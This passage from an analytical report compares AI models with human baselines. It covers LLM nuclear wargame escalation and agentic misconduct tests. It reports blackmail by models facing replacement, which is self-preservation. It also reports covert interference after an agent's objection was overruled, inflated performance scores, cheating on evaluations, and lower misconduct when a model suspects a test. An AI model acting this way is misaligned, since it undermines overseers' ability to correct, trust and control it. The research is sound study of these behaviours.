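The gap of more than 60 points between Pauly's officials and SIGNAL's players is harder to explain, because both the games and the people differed. SIGNAL's rules probably account for much of it. They made nuclear strikes easy to use and effective, and players with relevant experience behaved much like the others. But the Stanford undergraduates were less cautious than officials in similar games, so who played probably matters too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need officials and crowdworkers to play both kinds of game.

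## Whether AI models escalate more than people

To compare how AI models and people act in a crisis, researchers sometimes have both play the same wargame. More often, only the models play, and researchers compare the results with the history of real crises. Games without human players have produced the most alarming results, while the results of the main direct comparison are much less one-sided.

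### Experts and models in the same crisis

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats harassed an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

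In the first move, teams decided when the ships could open fire and how to use a new AI defence system. The system could either choose targets for a person to fire on, or choose targets and fire on them itself. By the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese militia members. Teams then chose among responses such as diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an invasion. The two moves offered 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, and teams could choose several at once.

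GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. All three are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to how current models behave. In each game, a single model simulated a whole team. It read the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote their discussion and stated their choices. For each configuration, ten simulated teams played each of eight versions of the game, for a total of 80 games.

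| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by people | Some actions it chose more often than people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | Hold fire unless fired upon, call up civilian reserves |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | Hold fire unless fired upon, let AI choose targets, gather domestic intelligence |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | Hold fire unless fired upon, let AI choose targets, use special forces |

The models were more aggressive than people in only some of their choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4o relied more on the AI weapon than people did, but only to choose targets, while a person decided whether to fire. All three models were also more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. In the second move, all three favoured increasing weapons production, but Lamparth and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern of escalation. Payne later wrote that their study showed models were significantly more aggressive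 than the experts, which overstates the evidence.

The number of matching actions is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because firing on a ship counts the same as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, yet it ordered the ships to fire on nearby Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models. Telling it the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

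A match also means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if half the human teams chose an action, a model's rate would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to reach significance. The models and the human teams could therefore differ substantially on some of the actions counted as matches.

The comparison also depended on how much discussion the model wrote before choosing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than people when they stated a team's choices directly, and came closer to people when they first wrote out a discussion. With longer discussions, GPT-4o became more aggressive than people. But the researchers' measure counts both foreign intelligence gathering and military action to preserve the status quo as aggressive, so a high score does not necessarily mean a desire to fight.

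Lamparth and colleagues told the models to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. The experiment therefore tested how well the models could imitate people, and a model asked for its own advice might choose differently. The imitation was also crude, since the models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when instructed to discuss the options.

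### Eight nations run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used no human players in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of the same model each governed a fictional nation for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

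The researchers ran each of five models ten times in three scenarios. One began just after a nation had invaded another, one began just after a nation had launched a cyber attack on another, and the third was neutral. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the course of the game. Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The table gives the results for the neutral scenario.

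| Model | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions | Average number per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Only about two in every thousand of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks, but it averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. A writer could make the model sound very safe or very dangerous by choosing which figure to report. Most human rates are shares of games or teams, so researchers should compare them with the share of games in which a model attacked. The average per game doesn't give that share, because a few games may contain most of the attacks.

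Rivera and colleagues remark that people in similar wargames and in real crises tend to be more cautious than the models. Nobody played this game with human leaders, so they are comparing results from different games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results in 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and o1.

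### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

Payne tested more recent models in a longer contest between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical ranks.

| Part of the ladder | Number of actions | Example |
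|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Return to the starting position | 1 | Move all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Impose sanctions or launch air strikes |
| Nuclear signals and threats against forces | 4 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons |
| Limited or expanded nuclear use | 3 | Strike a military target |
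| Final threats of strategic attack | 2 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack the capital and population centres |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, so none accommodated its opponent or withdrew. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

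The 95% may slightly overstate how often a side used nuclear weapons, because it includes everything from limited nuclear use upwards, even the two final threats, which are not strikes. Payne reports that players made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, they still count towards the 95%.

The rate of 20 out of 21 also comes from a small sample. If the games were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from 76% to almost 100%. But the games share three models and seven scenarios, so they provide less information than 21 independent games would. Nuclear use occurred at least once in every scenario, so treating the scenarios as the independent observations gives seven out of seven, with an interval from 59% to 100%. Neither interval accounts for how the results might differ with other models or rules.

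Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, sets these results beside the human taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and writes that among the models it "simply wasn't there". This is a mixed comparison, and human players' rates show how much that matters. People used nuclear weapons in 73% of games of SIGNAL, the online wargame, but in only 8% of the Cold War games with US officials. If the historical rate is zero, the contrast of 95 points splits in one of these ways:

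With SIGNAL's players: 95 − 0 = (95 − 73) + (73 − 0) = 22 + 73

With the officials: 95 − 0 = (95 − 8) + (8 − 0) = 87 + 8

The first number on the right is the difference between models and people in games, and the second is the difference between people in games and people in history. Most of the contrast comes from playing a game if SIGNAL's players are the baseline, but nearly all of it comes from the models if the officials are. Neither baseline is exact, because nobody has tested people in Payne's own game.

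### Rules that rewarded escalation

Under Payne's rules, as under SIGNAL's, escalation helped players win. The side that chose the more escalatory action on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so offering a concession usually meant losing territory. The scenarios added to the pressure to escalate. In a contest over minerals, whoever held more territory after 15 turns took everything. In another scenario, the prompt included a warning that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation".

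People might also refuse to make concessions under these rules, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears.

The rules did not make nuclear use inevitable, and the outcome also depended on which models were playing. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and escalated to threats against cities.

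GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under a deadline. It reached limited nuclear use or beyond in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not fully explain the difference. Still, a researcher who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was fairly restrained.

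Critics have also objected to the way Payne's simulation handled accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear signal or anything stronger, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace the choice with an action one to three steps higher. It never replaced a choice with a milder one. At a 10% risk, the chance of at least one accident in ten such choices is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The strongest threat against the other side's forces was one step below limited nuclear use, so an accident could turn that threat into a strike. The opponent saw only the strike, and could reasonably respond with another.

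Accidents certainly affected the most extreme results. Three games involved strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less severe. Payne says so, but the published rates still count both games as GPT-5.2 reaching strategic war.

Payne defends the accidents as imitating the misunderstandings and technical failures of real crises. That is a good reason to include them when studying how a crisis unfolds, but a measure of what models choose should exclude them. Still, accidents are unlikely to explain most of the escalation. Claude reached the first of the two final threats in ten of its 14 games, and explained in its written reasoning why it would threaten cities but not attack them. Even GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of several nuclear strikes and a final warning before a strategic attack, prior to the two accidents.

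### Training texts or instructions to win

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and cover much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are unlikely to become training data. Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation, and noted that it still needed testing.

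GPT-4-Base, which was trained on text but did not get the later safety training, provides some support for this idea. It launched far more nuclear attacks than GPT-4. The explanation it generated for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Some of the attacks may reflect confusion rather than strategy, since such a model follows instructions poorly.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings of a model's answers made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that looming defeat could overcome this reluctance. If so, later training counteracts a tendency to escalate that comes from the training texts, and which has more influence depends on the situation.

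League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the cause may be the game's objectives. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in three versions:

- Both sides set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
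- Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Only in this version did the crisis lead to nuclear use.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players could set their own goals and describe any move instead of picking from a menu. They say they do not know which of these two differences mattered. Their third version suggests that escalation doesn't require a menu, since nuclear use followed when Red got an objective, but a menu might still make escalation more likely.

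Larger experiments also suggest that the structure of the game affects escalation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games with four models, 80 in each of four versions of the game.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Standard | 65% |
| More states | 81% |
| Players know that the game will last ten rounds | 100% |
| Players can communicate | 42.5% |

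Models that knew when the game would end had no reason to preserve good relations for later rounds, and the same was true of SIGNAL's human players. A model that attacks near a known end point may therefore be responding to the rules much as people do.

The wording of a scenario can have a similar effect. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. Framing the dispute around coercion raised the overall rate of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%, and the rate rose for all eight models.

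A model's training texts and the goal it is given can both help explain why it escalates. The model may have learned from the texts that states win by making threats, and apply that lesson only when it is told to win. To separate the possible causes, League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without a set goal and with and without a menu. With 300 runs, half of them with a goal, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point effect of the goal. It would identify what makes a model escalate, but people would have to play the same versions to show whether the model reacts more strongly than they do.

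### One decision at a time

Models look much more restrained when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, including 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state, such as France or Pakistan, and could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The models gave about 380,000 answers across the benchmark.

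In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of those GLM answers recommended threats. Gemini had the highest share of answers recommending nuclear use, at 1.9%, but also the highest share recommending no escalation.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this benchmark and Payne's tournament. It reached limited nuclear use or beyond in 64% of Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in no more than 1.9% of the benchmark's crisis answers. Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players made roughly 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

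1 − 0.981³¹ = 0.45

A model that recommends nuclear use in about one answer in 50 could therefore produce it in about 45% of such games. The 50-point gap between that and Payne's 95% must have other causes, such as the scoring, the accidents and the way each side reacts to the other's escalation.

The benchmark has no human answers, and a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions. In the survey based on SIGNAL, 9% to 15% of people made nuclear use their top recommendation. The models might look more cautious than people by comparison, but the survey described different crises and offered different options.

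Single answers are also an unreliable measure of a model's tendencies. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. A human baseline therefore needs to use the same country, wording and options.

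### From the game to a real crisis

In a hypothetical example, people use nuclear weapons in 10% of games but would use them in only 2% of comparable real crises, while a model uses them in 30% of games. A study in which both play the same game would find a gap of 20 percentage points, and a study that compares the model's games with historical crises would find a gap of 28. How wrong each figure is depends on what the model would do in a real crisis.

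| Model in a real crisis | True gap between model and people | Error when both play the same game | Error when comparing the model's games with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 points | −8 | 0 |
| 22% | 20 points | 0 | +8 |
| 10% | 8 points | +12 | +20 |

People are bolder in games than in life, so if the model acts in a real crisis as it does in the game, the same-game study understates how much more aggressive than people it would be. If the model becomes much more cautious in a real crisis, as in the last row, both studies exaggerate the gap.

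The human wargames do not rule out that people are more cautious in games than in real life. If they are, and a model behaves the same in both, a study in which people and the model play the same game would overstate how much more aggressive the model is. Real stakes would therefore not necessarily make a model look worse by comparison.

There is also no direct evidence of how these models would behave in a real nuclear crisis. They would most likely act as advisers, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models made the decisions themselves and competed for territory under rules that no adviser would face.

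An official would also write the model's instructions, which could matter as much as the choice of model. League and Dawson's runs suggest that a model asked how to settle a dispute on its own country's terms may recommend far more dangerous steps than one left to set its own goals.

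## Tests of AI misconduct that lack a human baseline

Researchers can usually find some human figure to compare with a model's for generosity and even nuclear escalation, but often have none for blackmail, sabotage and cheating by AI agents. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which eight of nine safety benchmarks (standard tests of a model's safety) had no human baseline. When people take part in this kind of research, it is often as graders. For *SchemeArena* (2026), which tests whether agents covertly pursue goals of their own, people labelled 250 records of agents' behaviour so that the researchers could check an automated grader.

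### The blackmail scenario

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was about to replace Alex with another AI system and that he was having an affair, but nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. In the main version, Alex also had the goal of serving American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook.

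The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the board could not be reached, and the people next in line agreed with Kyle. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

The table gives the share of 100 runs in which some of the models resorted to blackmail.

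| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. In another scenario, a rival company asked for confidential blueprints, and every model leaked them in at least some runs. Instructions not to do such things helped only partly, reducing Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

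The runs without a threat or a conflict are good evidence that these pressures caused the blackmail. But no people took part, so the study measures A_T but neither H_L nor H_R. Anthropic likens such a model to a trusted employee who turns against the company, but nobody knows how often employees would resort to blackmail in the same situation. If half of them would threaten Kyle, GPT-4o would be much less likely than people to do so, and Claude Opus 4 much more likely. If almost none would, both models would be worse than people.

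No published study appears to have put people through this scenario or a close equivalent. A questionnaire would be easy to run, but the experiment with electric shocks showed that people's predictions about their own conduct can differ greatly from what they do. It is also unclear what a person should stand to lose, since dismissal from a job is not the same as deletion.

### Runs that Claude Opus 4 took to be real

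Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it thought the scenario was real. The researchers added an instruction to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use, and ran this version 500 times.

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The situation was a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
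| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

The gap of almost 49 points resembles hypothetical bias, and it has the same direction as in the shock experiment, where people treated a stranger worse when the money seemed real. But the model's suspicion of a test may not have caused its restraint. Experiments on hypothetical bias normally assign people to real or imaginary payment at random, so the two groups are otherwise alike. Here, each run's group depended on whether the model itself suspected a test. Dwelling on odd details in the emails during a particular run could have led it both to suspect a test and to find reasons not to threaten Kyle.

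People in those experiments also know whether they will be paid, whereas Claude Opus 4 was wrong every time it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour, so we can't be sure that it believed what it stated.

Comparing these runs with those that had no notice is more informative, because the researchers controlled whether the notice was included. The percentages in the table imply 59 cases of blackmail in the 107 "real" runs and 21 in the 324 "test" runs. Even if Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed Kyle in all 69 undecided runs, the total would be 149 out of 500, or 30%. Without the notice, its rate was 86% or 96%, depending on the version. Asking the model to consider whether it was in a test therefore reduced blackmail by at least 56 percentage points. The notice may have made the model suspicious, or it may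 have made it think longer before acting.

Researchers could get closer to an experiment on hypothetical bias by telling the model in a random half of runs that the situation is real and in the other half that it is a test, though they couldn't ensure that the model believed them.

### Near-zero rates in 2026

Other researchers have since repeated the scenario with smaller and newer models. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports that two small models that companies can run cheaply used blackmail in 61% to 68% of runs under permissive instructions. A 2026 follow-up tested 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. The instructions ranged from a warning not to endanger people to a statement that all strategies were acceptable.

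GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 resorted to blackmail in 0% or 1% of runs in every condition tested, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. The rates were much higher for Claude Opus 4 and for GPT-4.1, which scored 91% in the same project. Some recent models from other developers also had high rates, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 94%. A low rate in this scenario is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in others. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

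Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its situation is probably a test, makes the low rates harder to interpret. Let q be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, T its rate of misconduct in those runs and R its rate in the rest. Then:

measured rate = q × T + (1 − q) × R

For Claude Opus 4, T is 6.5% and R is 55.1%, so the measured rate is 26% if the model recognises the test in 60% of runs, but 9% if it does so in 95%. A new model could therefore score much better than an old one just by recognising tests more often.

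Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning, and it responded the same way in all 100 runs. If it recognised the test every time, q is 1 and the result contains no information about R. The researchers couldn't see the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so their q is unknown. Anthropic also published the code for the scenario in 2025, so it may be in newer models' training data. Recognition alone doesn't explain the low rates, because Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail even after stating that it was in a test, while the newer models almost never did.

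Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. They found agents that secretly altered code, helped a user hide fraud, mislabelled records to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on a model, and the project lead overruled the objection. The table shows how often some of the agents then interfered with the experiment, in 20 runs each.

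| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered and told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

The last four models in the table had scored 0% or 1% for blackmail, but they still overrode their colleagues in some of these runs. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, mainly with two models, and they warn against using the rates to rank models. With only twenty runs, a model that never interfered secretly could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

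Gemini 3.1 Pro did not behave better in the runs where it suspected a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. We therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

Human data would help decide which of these actions count as misconduct. An engineer who halts an experiment on ethical grounds and tells the team might be insubordinate, but some people would call the engineer conscientious. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to a company's founder when the founder asked, but refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, it warned the investors without telling the founder. We can't say whether the model is unusually obedient or disloyal without knowing how human assistants behave in the same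 position.

### Deception and the money at stake

The blackmail study compares models that face a threat with models that don't. A small 2026 experiment varied how much was at stake. GPT-5 acted as head of strategic analysis for a company's US projects and was instructed to put US interests first. Its group and the international group each had a budget of $3 million. GPT-5 had to report its group's performance score, which was 71.3% according to private data. The prompt implied that a score of at least 90% would prevent a budget cut or secure an increase.

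The table gives the approximate share of 50 runs in which GPT-5 inflated the score.

| Change in the budget | To avoid a loss | To make a gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28% | 2% |
| $1.5 million | 40% | 12% |
| $2 million | 44% | 14% |
| $2.5 million | 60% | 20% |
| $3 million | 64% | 20% |

GPT-5 deceived more often as the sum grew, and much more often to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. It never deceived when the budget was going to stay the same, or when nothing suggested that the score would affect the decision.

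Losing $1 million may matter more than gaining $1 million because each extra dollar is worth less to a group that already has more. If the value of a budget grows with its logarithm, a fall from $3 million to $2 million matters as much as a rise from $3 million to $4.5 million, since 3 ÷ 2 = 4.5 ÷ 3. GPT-5 deceived in 28% of runs to avoid that loss and in 12% to obtain that gain, a borderline difference with 50 runs each. In a more direct test, GPT-5 lied in 26% of runs to keep a $4 million budget from falling to $3 million, but in 2% to raise a $3 million budget to $4 million. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, so the starting point itself seems to matter.

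People also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, and GPT-5 may have picked up this tendency from human writing. It may also have learned that lying to protect something is more excusable than lying to get ahead. But no people took the test, so we don't know whether GPT-5's response to the stakes was stronger or weaker than people's would have been. The die-roll experiments, in which larger payoffs barely changed how much people lied, are a poor substitute because people in them lied to gain money for themselves. A fair human baseline would need people who might lose something their own group already had.

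The experiment used only one scenario and one goal. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same difference between losses and gains, with higher rates of deception. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show this difference. Better training could explain its absence, but so could evaluation awareness, since Sonnet 4.6's output often included remarks that the dilemma looked artificial.

### The dispute over human baselines

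*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were excited when a chimpanzee saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, think studies of scheming make a similar mistake when they treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a finding. A system whose answers vary will sometimes misbehave even if it has no harmful goal.

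Summerfield and colleagues mainly ask for control conditions, which need not involve people. For example, a model may waver when researchers tell it both to complete a task and to shut itself down. Researchers could check whether it wavers as much when they tell it to recommend one dessert but also say that another is better. If it does, the first result may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive. The blackmail study did include runs without a threat or a conflict, but Summerfield and colleagues object that the other runs pushed the model so hard towards blackmail that they show little about how often it would happen in practice.

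To explore this, one critic rewrote the scenario so that the company planned to move a product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model and its staff behaved more professionally. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half. The results changed greatly again when the critic removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A human comparison would have to give people that instruction too.

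Other critics argue that many ordinary people would also threaten Kyle in such a contrived scenario, just as many would pull the lever in a trolley problem. Only a human baseline could settle whether they are right. If they are, the scenario causes the blackmail, and the models are behaving much as people would.

Some defenders of the study accept that many people would also resort to blackmail, but deny that this excuses the model. People would be trying to save themselves, which is understandable in a human, but developers do not want an AI system to harm anyone to preserve itself. On this view, a model should be judged by what its developers trained it to do, whatever people would have done. In the runs where the only threat was replacement, several models resorted to blackmail even though their replacement had the same goals, which supports the defenders' concern.

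Defenders also describe the study as an existence proof. They argue that safety training should have prevented blackmail, and that a single clear failure shows it doesn't always do so. The argument establishes that a model can resort to blackmail without being told to, but not how often that would happen in ordinary use, which Summerfield and colleagues call propensity, or that a model is more dangerous than an employee. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims.

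Scale is another reason to be stricter with AI. Anthropic points out that the risk of a model meeting such a situation grows as companies use models more widely. If people and a model both misbehave in one of every 10,000 tempting situations, a person who meets ten in a career will probably never misbehave, while a model with millions of copies may meet ten million and misbehave about 1,000 times.

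However, a million people who met ten situations each would also misbehave about 1,000 times. The number of copies therefore justifies a stricter standard only if AI creates more tempting situations rather than taking over those people already face. A better argument is that copies of a model have the same weaknesses. Someone who finds an email that provokes one copy to misbehave can send it to all the others, whereas a million employees would react in different ways. A company deciding whether to replace its staff with a model would still want to know how often the staff misbehave.

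### What a human cheating rate would require

Cheating on set tasks should be easier to compare, because people can attempt many of the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table gives the rates for five of the 20 models.

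| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because AISI used an automated monitor that can miss attempts.

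No comparable figures exist for humans, and die-roll experiments can't provide them because misreporting a roll takes no skill. Researchers would need to test people who can do the tasks, which for AISI's tests means security specialists rather than crowdworkers.

The same actions would also have to count as cheating for people and models. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it. If a person did this, a manager might call it carelessness. AISI counts searching the internet for a solution as cheating, though many professionals do it every day. People would therefore need to see the same rules as the models, and the graders should not know whose work they are judging. AISI's monitor also reads the models' written reasoning, which people don't normally produce. Asking people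 to think aloud might discourage them from cheating, so it would be fairer to grade both groups on their actions alone.

For a fair comparison, people would need the same opportunities to cheat as the model, including any tasks that can't be solved honestly. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems. The rate at which people cheat on solvable tasks would be a poor comparison for the model's behaviour on this one.

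What participants have seen others do can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A hypothetical human cheating rate of 50% would be higher than the first figure and much lower than the second.

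A human baseline would also need to account for the stakes. A security specialist caught cheating could lose a job or a client, while a volunteer in a study risks very little and a model risks nothing. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model's cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may be true of models, but it isn't a safe assumption about people, who were more likely to return a lost wallet when it held more money.

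Comparing low rates also requires large samples. Suppose people cheat in 4% of attempts and a model in 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 360 attempts by people and as many by the model. They would need more if each person made several attempts, because a few habitual cheats could account for most of the human cheating.

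## Designing and correcting a comparison

The surest way to improve a weak human baseline is to give people's choices real consequences. If that is impossible, survey methods can reduce hypothetical bias, and simple arithmetic can show how large an error would overturn a result.

### Real consequences for people

Paying for every choice is expensive, so many experimenters pay for one at random, as Holt and Laury did with their gambles. For *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had people play seven games at the London School of Economics with £10 at stake in each, then drew one game and paid everyone for it. Under this rule, a player who gives away £5 in a dictator game loses about 71p (£5 ÷ 7) on average, and the other player gains the same amount. The trade-off between them is the same as in a game that is certain to count, but the money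 matters less relative to boredom and effort.

Paying only some participants makes large sums affordable. If 200 people in a dictator game each divided $1,000, paying them all would cost $200,000, but paying out one decision in 100 would cost $2,000. However, giving away $300 would then cost a participant only $3 on average, and people may not treat the choice as one about $1,000. Paying one person in ten worked well in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' study of patience, but so did paying nobody, so the study is only weak evidence that the method would work for generosity. Researchers could check by paying everyone in a smaller group. They should also describe the same lottery to the AI model, since a one-in-100 chance of $1,000 is a different stake from a guaranteed $1,000.

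Another option is to let people give to a real charity, which removes doubts about whether the recipient exists. The model's choice can then have a real effect too, because researchers can donate whatever it allocates and truthfully tell it that they will, although the model still gives up nothing.

In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested how a charity changes the dictator game. Participants divided €5 in one or two of four versions of the game. A few days later, they left another session with €15 in cash and met a woman collecting for a different charity. The table compares the gifts in each version with what the same people gave her.

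| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with later donation |
|---|---|---|
| Another student receives the money | 28% | 0.21 |
| A charity receives it | 45% | 0.18 |
| A charity receives it, and the giver earned it | 27% | 0.58 |
| As above, and the giver meets a collector face to face | 24% | 0.65 |

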